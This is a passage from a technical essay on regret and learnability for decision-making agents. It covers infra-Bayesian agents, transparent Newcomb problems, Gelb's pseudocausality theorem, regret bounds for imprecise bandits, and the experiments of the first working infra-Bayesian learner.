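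The essay illustrates this with an agent that has prepared only for bandits. Its first action loses 1 per turn and its second loses nothing. The agent takes the first action for as long as its observations alternate (0, 1, 0, 1 and so on), then switches permanently to the second. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the alternation lasts t turns with probability 1/2ᵗ, so the agent loses 2 in total on average, and it loses little more in any other bandit. Over a million turns its regret is negligible. But if the observations alternate forever, which is not an unusual case, the agent loses 1 every turn.

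Preparing the agent for a longer list of environments only moves the weakness to other sequences. An agent prepared for every environment with finitely many hidden states can't have this weakness on an alternating sequence, because one of those environments produces it. It can still have the weakness on a sequence that marks the square-free numbers (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), which no finite-state environment produces.

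The danger is smaller for some broad priors than these examples suggest. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied a predictor that weighs all computable sequences by simplicity. They proved that if every even-numbered bit of a sequence is the same, the predictor comes to predict those bits correctly, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no program and the whole sequence is therefore not one it considers. Nobody has proved this for sequences whose even bits are only usually the same. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to an agent that acts, since the agent might accept losses now because it expects a large reward later.

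Predictors make realizability especially hard to satisfy. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who repeatedly play a known game. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's assumption is false. Finding a natural class that contains strategies that do well against all its members is called the grain of truth problem, and it is still open in general.

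### Regret against the worst case

For infra-Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses are sets of environments, the regret for a set Λ is

Regret(π, Λ) = [max over π′ of the lowest V(π′, e) in Λ] − [the lowest V(π, e) in Λ].

The definition of learnability stays the same, except that it uses sets of environments instead of single environments. The true environment only has to belong to one of the sets.

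The simple bandit learner still works here. Suppose one action guarantees an average of at least 0.6 per turn, and the rest of the environment is unspecified. Over many tries, that action's average can't stay below 0.6. The learner always prefers the action with the best average so far, so its own average can't stay below 0.6 either, whatever an opponent does with the other actions.

Sets also remove the weakness for square-free numbers. Suppose the agent loses 2 whenever it observes a 1, and again loses 1 on each turn it takes the costly action. Its list includes the set "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0, and anything may happen elsewhere". Within this set, the worst an opponent could do to a sensible agent is show a 1 on the remaining two thirds of turns, so the agent would lose about 1.33 per turn. The opponent could also show a 1 on exactly the square-free turns, about 61% of them.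 An agent with the weakness would then lose 1.22 per turn from the 1s and another 1 from taking the costly action, or 2.22 in total. That is much worse than 1.33, so an agent with low regret against this set can't have the weakness, even though the set describes the square-free sequence only approximately.

The guarantee is less useful when rewards are higher than the set's minimums. Suppose that in every environment in the set, leaving a hot stove alone gives an average reward of at least 0.5 a turn and touching it gives at least 0.3. An agent that touches the stove whenever its average reward so far exceeds 0.6 has essentially no regret against this set, because it stops touching the stove before its average gets near 0.5. But if leaving the stove alone gives 0.9 and touching it gives 0.7, the agent's average never falls to 0.6, so it touches the stove every turn and still has essentially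 no regret against the set.

According to the essay, adding sets such as "everything apart from the stove costs me at most c on average", for many values of c, fails because the average needs a period. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck violates every such set. If the period is the agent's whole life, the set depends on γ, and then it can include claims like "the stove burns you for the first half of your life, then turns things to gold", which an agent could test only by spending half its life touching the stove.

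### Transparent Newcomb and pseudocausality

When the set describes a predictor, a policy with low regret against the set may not be a good policy in the original problem. Gelb shows this using Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

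| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Loss if the prediction is right | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0 | 1 |
| Take one | Take both | 0 | 0.999 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Take both | Take one | 1 | 1 |

The first two policies are the best, since Omega fills the box for both. The last column shows how an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates them when its hypothesis is the supra-POMDP for this problem, in which the predicted policy can be anything and a contradiction ends the process. Suppose Omega wrongly expects an agent with the second policy to take both boxes whatever it sees. The box is then empty, so the agent takes both, as Omega expected, and gets $1,000. The agent would contradict the prediction only if the box were full, which never happens under this prediction.

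The second and third policies therefore tie at 0.999. The agent learns to expect an empty box, and low regret doesn't require it to take only one box if it ever sees a full box. Repeating the problem doesn't help, because the same false prediction persists in every round. A larger reward for contradicting Omega wouldn't help either, because the agent never gets to contradict it.

The outcome depends on which observation Omega bases its decision on. In another version, Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only that box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An agent with this policy contradicts every harmful false prediction, because Omega leaves the box empty only when it predicts that the agent will then take both, and the agent takes one. The worst-case loss is therefore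 the true loss, and the infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy.

Pseudocausality is a condition that the second version satisfies and the first doesn't. A Newcomb-like problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible histories all agree with what π* would have done is also optimal. In the first version, an agent that always takes both boxes has only one possible history, in which it sees an empty box and takes both. The second policy in the table would do the same there, but it is optimal and always taking both isn't, so it can't serve as π*. The policy in the last row rules out the other optimal policy in the same way. Ordinary Newcomb, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging all satisfy the condition.

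### A predictor that sometimes errs

Adding a little noise fixes the first version. Omega now fills the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing a full one. Gelb then sets the loss at 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, and β = 0.999 for $1,000.

Consider again the agent that takes one box if it is full and both if it is empty, facing an Omega that always expects it to take both. In each episode, the box is empty with probability 1 − ε, and nothing contradicts the prediction. With probability ε the box is full, the agent takes one, and the process ends in a contradiction. A history counts towards the expected loss only if it contains no contradiction anywhere. Over n episodes, the expected average loss is therefore

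β × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 1%, this is 0.989 for one episode, 0.37 for a hundred and about 0.00004 for a thousand. An agent that always takes both boxes never contradicts the prediction, and its loss stays at β × (1 − ε) = 0.989 for any number of episodes. The two agents tie if they play once, but over many episodes the one that takes the full box alone does far better.

This agent can lose more when the environment mixes false predictions with correct ones than when every prediction is false. Over 1,000 episodes, the worst environment makes about 98 false predictions, and the agent's average loss is 0.037. Over 100,000 episodes, even one false prediction lowers the expected loss, because the chance of a contradiction removes more loss than the false prediction adds. The worst case is then an Omega that is always right, and the agent's loss is the true 0.001.

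This takes longer when errors are rarer. If ε is one in a million, the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ falls below 1% only after about 4.6 million episodes.

### Gelb's theorem

The theorem in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* generalises this to any Newcomb-like problem that ends after a fixed number of steps, satisfies pseudocausality, and is repeated forever with discount γ. As γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the supra-POMDP approaches the lowest loss in the original problem, and any family of policies that becomes optimal for the supra-POMDP also becomes optimal for the original problem.

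Half of the proof is immediate. Omega's predictions may all be correct, so a policy's worst-case loss is at least its true loss, and therefore at least the true optimum L*.

For the other half, suppose the agent follows π* in every episode, and a false prediction counts as harmful if it raises the loss in that episode above L*. A harmful prediction must have some chance of being contradicted. If it had none, every outcome possible under it would agree with π*, so by pseudocausality the predicted policy would itself be optimal and the loss would equal L*. Because there are only finitely many cases, the chance that a harmful prediction goes uncontradicted for an episode is at most some number s below 1.

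If there are m harmful predictions, the expected loss is at most sᵐ, because the history has to survive all of them. It is also at most L* plus the loss that m bad episodes can add, which is small for an agent that cares about many episodes. Suppose s is 0.99 and the agent cares about 100,000 episodes. If m is 500 or more, the first bound puts the loss below 0.007. If m is less than 500, the second puts it at most 0.005 above L*. Both margins shrink to zero as the agent becomes more patient.

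The theorem requires a predictor that considers one episode at a time. It doesn't cover Demski's mugger, who comes back every week because of the same coin toss, since that whole series is a single episode that never ends. The theorem also compares policies for a problem that is already among the agent's hypotheses. It yields a result about learning only when combined with a proof that the agent's whole list of hypotheses is learnable.

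### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability gives no rate. For that, theorists prove bounds on total regret over N rounds, and a bound that grows like √N means that the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√N. (The notation Õ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.)

In "Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits", each arm comes with an unknown credal set of outcome distributions. In every round, nature sees which arm the agent chose and picks any distribution from that arm's set. Regret is N times the best arm's guaranteed reward, minus what the agent earns. Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data, picks the arm that the most optimistic of them recommends, and stays with it until the results narrow the set down. Its regret is at most

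Õ(R × S⁻¹ × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) × √N),

plus a term that hardly grows with N. Here D_Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, D_W is the number of constraints each one places on the outcomes, R measures the size of the hypotheses, and S measures how sharply the constraints cut across the edge of the space of possible outcomes. There can be infinitely many arms. The conditions are strict, however. A hypothesis may restrict only the average outcome, it must do so by linear equations and not by inequalities, the unknown parameters must enter those equations linearly, and the reward must be a convex function of the outcome with a limited slope.

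Kosoy gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed but unknown number of trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema may change with the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Ordinary bandit theory can't handle this unpredictable split. The agent in Kosoy's example learns the settings that give the shortest guaranteed waiting time, with a regret of Õ(√N).

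Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to any problem where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. They don't compare the agent with the best action in hindsight because, in some tasks with several steps, regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The test for learnability measures how much reward an agent could be missing if the true hypothesis is one it can't tell apart from its current beliefs to within ε. If that amount shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, then regret grows more slowly than N. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, regret outgrows Nᵖ for every p below 1. The agent gets its estimates from a small prediction market, as in a logical inductor, with one bettor for each hypothesis and a pessimistic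 bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates reward.

For linear problems like Kosoy's, the dependence on the hypotheses' dimension improves from D_Z² to D_Z. For a decision process with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a credal set for each transition, regret over T episodes is at most Õ(√(H²S³AT)). The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). Ignoring the hidden factors, with 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, the new bound is uninformative for the first 2 million episodes and brings average regret down to 1% after 20 billion. Appel and Kosoy don't address computing time, which might matter more in practice.

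Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner with Õ(√T) regret for a setting where the arms and the outcomes each fill a ball and the constraints are linear. No learner can do better, up to logarithmic factors. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or if the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. The problem remains easy when the list of arms is short.

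*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives a related result for agents that only predict. The learner may name several answers, and it succeeds if at least one is correct and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in N rounds is always constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the hypotheses.

### Whether the bounds cover predictors

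The theorems in these papers apply to some Newcomb-like problems, though none of the papers is about such problems. In the traffic model, nature moves after seeing which arm the agent pulls, so Newcomb's problem with an always accurate predictor is a bandit with two arms, one worth $1,000,000 and the other $1,000.

If the agent observes something before it acts, each arm has to be a whole policy, so transparent Newcomb has four arms. Kosoy quotes a standard regret bound of 8√(KN ln N) + 3K for bandits with K arms, N rounds and rewards between −1 and 1. For four arms and a million rounds, that is about 59,500, or 0.06 a round, so the learner follows one of the two best policies at least 97% of the time. This holds even in the version that defeats the infra-Bayesian agent, because the learner doesn't model Omega and only records what each policy earns. However, the number of policies soon becomes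 too large for the agent to try them all. Omega must also respond to the policy the agent is following in that round, even if the agent is only experimenting with it. The troll in Troll Bridge doesn't do this.

When sets are attached to single states and actions, as in Appel and Kosoy's decision processes, the guarantee holds even against a predictor but may be very weak. In counterfactual mugging, the agent does nothing on heads, so the best such hypothesis is that heads brings anything from $0 to $10,000. A policy of paying then guarantees an average of −$50 and refusing guarantees $0, so an agent that always refuses has no regret by this standard. Appel and Kosoy's general framework also allows sets attached to whole policies, which would make paying worth $4,950 on average, but neither of the two cases they work out involves a predictor.

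Gelb's supra-POMDPs achieve the same thing without listing every policy, by letting the total probability fall below one when the agent contradicts a prediction. All three bandit papers require non-empty sets of full probability distributions, so their bounds don't apply to this construction.

### Optimality with a grain of truth

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, instead keep single hypotheses and assume that the list contains the truth, even though the truth includes the agent. Their agent has no model of its environment. At each step, it uses its record of past actions, observations and rewards to predict the discounted reward that will follow each action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except when it explores at random, which it does at a small fixed rate. Its predictions come from a weighted mixture of many predictors, which it updates as a Bayesian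 would.

The grain of truth condition requires the mixture to include the correct predictor of the agent's own rewards. This is circular, because the agent's behaviour depends on what is in the mixture. One way to satisfy the condition is to let the environment and all the predictors use a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself.

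Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, with suitable settings, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value with probability 1, but they give no rate. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because at each moment it compares the agent with the best policy available from its current situation. In Hell every policy earns nothing, so an agent that lands there by taking the wrong first action counts as optimal from then on. This matters for an agent that explores at a constant rate, because it will eventually step into any trap within reach.

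The theorem covers environments that respond to the agent's history and current action, but not to its policy. These include predictors that rely on the agent's past behavior. For example, if Omega pays on heads whenever the agent paid the last time it was asked, each $100 payment brings an average of $10,000 before the next request, so a patient agent should pay. The theorem doesn't cover a predictor that reads the agent's code, unless its forecasts can be written as a function of the action, as in ordinary Newcomb.

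### The standards compared

No agent can meet all these standards at once. In counterfactual mugging with fresh coins, refusing is the only ratifiable policy, and its regret against the best policy is $4,950 a round. The table also lists the standards that other designs aim for.

| Standard | What meets it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifiability: no action is better, given the policy | Value-based reward learners, if they converge | They refuse Omega, and take both boxes if the predictor can't foresee single choices |
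| Earn at least what any easily identified option guarantees | The auction-based agent of Oesterheld and colleagues | It has no reason to accept a loss this round for a gain in later ones |
| Follow the best policy according to early beliefs | Policy selection, by an informal argument | Troll Bridge; the result depends on how early the beliefs are |
| No small change in one situation looks better to the agent | UDT1.01 | The agent's estimates may be wrong, and some improvements need many changes at once |
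| Vanishing regret in every environment on a list | A bandit learner that tries whole policies | Traps, predictors that judge a whole life, a true environment that isn't on the list, too many policies |
| Vanishing regret against the worst case of a set | Infra-Bayesian agents, for learnable classes | Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor; worlds kinder than the set |
| Value within ε of the best in the long run | The model-free universal agent, given a grain of truth | It ignores whatever the agent has already lost for good |
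| Decisions that eventually suit every stage of the agent's own beliefs (Demski's Learning-UDT) | No known design | No agent can meet it if every round uses the same coin |

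## What working implementations show

Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, but for years it existed only as mathematics. The blog post *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025) describes the theory's leading researchers as "bizarrely uninterested in actual implementational details" and content to prove regret bounds. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only stateless problems, where the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and its actions don't affect later rounds.

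### Storing a set by its corners

An infra-Bayesian belief is usually an infinite set of evaluators, which no program can store. But the agent only needs the lowest value in the set, which it can find from the set's corners. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.45. The expected value of a bet on the coin changes at a constant rate with that probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the interval, and the agent only needs to store the two ends. With two slot machine arms, each with its own interval, the possible environments form a rectangle, and the agent stores its four corners.

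The program can discard points that aren't corners even as it learns, because an update never turns one into a new corner. The update rule, which carries forward the value of branches that didn't happen, is linear. A point between two corners therefore stays between them, and the program only has to update the corners it has.

The program can combine hypotheses by averaging them with weights, as a Bayesian would, or by leaving them unweighted and evaluating against the worst one. It can also nest these methods, so an agent can have ordinary probabilities about one question and none about another.

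Each evaluator contains a probability distribution over whole histories, and there are far too many histories to list. For an arm that gives a reward of 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, the order of the results doesn't matter, so the program stores only the number of pulls and rewards. Suppose the arm's reward probability is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the agent starts with even odds. After 7 rewards in 10 pulls, the counts give a probability of about 97% that it is 0.7, which matches Bayes' theorem.

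To choose an action, the agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of each policy in a grid, such as pulling the first arm with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. It picks the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the policy and the action, so a simulated predictor can respond to the policy.

Searching a grid of policies takes little compute for a single choice between two actions, since varying the probability in steps of a tenth gives only eleven policies. If the agent could respond differently to each of ten observations, the same grid would have 11¹⁰ policies, or about 26 billion, and the agent would have to score them all at every step.

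### Two bandits

The first experiment checks the arithmetic with a set that has only one member. The worst case is then the only case, so the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues gave this agent and a Bayesian agent the same hypotheses and the same uniform prior, then ran both on four two-armed bandits. With matching random seeds, the two agents made identical choices and had identical regret throughout.

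In the second experiment, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change at every step, and for all the agent knows, an opponent is setting them. The worst case is 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2 and averages at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if arm 1 pays better for a thousand steps, because an opponent could lower arm 1's probability as soon as the agent tries it.

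The experiment compares the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that can't learn, because each is certain that the truth is one particular corner of the rectangle. The one that is certain the arms' rewards are 0.7 and 0.4 always pulls arm 1. Its regret is at most 0.5 per step, which occurs when the rewards are actually 0.3 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret is at most 0.3 per step, which occurs when the rewards are 0.7 and 0.4.

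This is a weak baseline. Arm 2 is the better arm at the other three corners, and a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the rectangle expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that the Bayesian needs a prior that the intervals don't supply, which is true, but here most of the obvious priors lead to the same choice. Planners from robust reinforcement learning, an older field that also maximises the worst case over a set of models, would pull arm 2 as well.

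The infra-Bayesian agent's regret in this bandit can grow linearly with the number of steps, which Aryal and colleagues list among the limits of their work. They measure regret against the arm that was actually better. The regret bounds for imprecise bandits instead compare the agent with the best guarantee. By that standard this agent has no regret from the first step, because the experimenters told it the intervals, which the learners in those theorems have to discover.

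### Newcomb's problem

In the third experiment, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one box with probability

q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) therefore predicts one box exactly as often as the agent takes it, and a predictor with α = 0.5 is tossing a coin. Taking one box earns 10q on average and taking both earns 10q + 1, so the policy earns 10q + (1 − p). Substituting for q gives

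11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

Expected earnings rise with the probability of taking one box when the predictor is more than 55% accurate. Below 55%, always taking both boxes is best, and at exactly 55% every policy earns $5.50. At 90% accuracy, always taking one box earns $9 and always taking both earns $2. The threshold is higher than the 50.05% in the traditional version of Newcomb's problem because the small box is worth a tenth of the large one here, instead of a thousandth.

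In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program chose the best policy at each level of accuracy. It didn't need to learn anything, because its model contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and observations didn't change its beliefs. The problem also left nothing unspecified, so worst-case reasoning made no difference. The run shows that the program scores policies, and so treats the prediction as varying with its choice. Any agent that calculated the sum above would have done equally well.

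Aryal and colleagues write that the agent takes one box for the correct reason, unlike an agent following evidential decision theory, which also takes one box but misjudges the causal structure. This experiment can't distinguish the two agents because both take one box. They would act differently in XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* analyzes both problems theoretically, along with transparent and noisy versions of Newcomb's problem, but Aryal and colleagues ran only the opaque-box version.

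They also report, without figures, that the same approach finds the best policy in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, including the variant in which dying in Aleppo is less bad. In that variant an agent should flee with probability 2/3, which value-based learners reach only with careful tuning. A grid in steps of 0.1 doesn't include 2/3, so the agent would choose 0.7 instead, but with the payoffs Bell and colleagues used, this lowers the average reward of 6.67 by less than 0.02.

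### The trap

Only the last experiment requires the agent to learn while part of the world stays open. One of two arms returns 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm is a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The reported regrets imply that this happens on 1% of that arm's pulls and that each run has 100 pulls. The trap arm therefore averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull, which is 9.6 less than the other arm.

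The Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents both assign ordinary probabilities to which arm gives the higher reward. The Bayesian also assigns a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian does not. The agents in the table always take the action that currently looks best.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
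| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't initially know which arm is the trap. Once one arm seems to give higher rewards, the agent has reason to switch to the other, because in the worst case the arm with higher rewards is the trap. In at least half of the runs in mostly risky worlds, it pulled the trapped arm no more than once. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well.

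The Bayesian who expects only 1% of worlds to be risky values the better arm at 0.7 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.6, which is more than 0.3, so it keeps pulling the trap. Almost nothing except a catastrophe will change its estimate. At 1% a pull, the chance of a catastrophe within 100 pulls is about 63%, which fits the rate in the table, and the median regret corresponds to about 63 pulls of the trap. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which the Bayesian samples one hypothesis from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this barely helped (median regret 595). With the right prior, it raised median regret to 28.8, probably because the agent kept drawing the wrong hypothesis about which arm was the trap until it had seen enough results.

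In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution leads to high regret. It settles on the arm that gives a reward of 0.3 when the other gives 0.7, and 99 such pulls account for its median regret of 39.6. The median slightly understates the Bayesian agent's regret because it doesn't reflect the one world in a hundred that is risky, where that agent loses about 600. Including those worlds, the Bayesian agent's average regret is probably around 7, still far below 40.

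How much the robust agent gains therefore depends on how wrong the Bayesian is, and this Bayesian is very wrong. If r is the probability that the world is risky, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10r. The catastrophe is so bad that this exceeds 0.3 only when r is below 4%. A Bayesian who initially gave the risky world a probability of 50%, or even 10%, would avoid the trap much as the infra-Bayesian does.

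The program's weighted mixtures could make the infra-Bayesian agent less cautious. It might give most of its weight to "the world is safe" and the rest, w, to "the world is safe or risky, with no way to tell which". The worst-case calculation then treats all of w as weight on the risky world, so the agent takes the better arm when w is below 4%. This is the same threshold as the Bayesian's, and someone has to choose w, just as with the Bayesian's prior.

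### What nobody has built yet

Aryal and colleagues have published their code online and say that some of the follow-up work, especially on multi-step decisions, is under way. No multi-step version had appeared by early December 2026. The current program handles only single-step decisions with finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. The researchers regard large hypothesis classes and learned approximations (such as neural networks) as open problems. The restriction to one step matters most for updateless behaviour. In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees how the coin landed and then acts, and it pays only because its update has kept the value of the other branch. None of the four experiments has an observation followed by a choice within the same round, so none tests whether a running agent would keep to its plan.

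Nobody seems to have implemented policy selection. Demski's description leaves some choices to the programmer, and the agent would also need a logical inductor. Programmers have implemented the inductor's algorithm in Python, but it is extremely slow. UDT1.01 is further from being implemented because it still lacks a full definition.

Updateless agents that reason by proof have been easier to run, because a program can efficiently check which statements hold in the logic of provability. Researchers used such a program to test the usual modal agent, which tries payoffs from best to worst, and gave it a default action to take if it found no proof. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the box only if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that the agent will take one box, the agent took its default action, whichever action that was. The researchers thought they had already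 proved a different result on a whiteboard, but they rechecked that proof and found a mistake. They then proved by hand that the program's result was correct.
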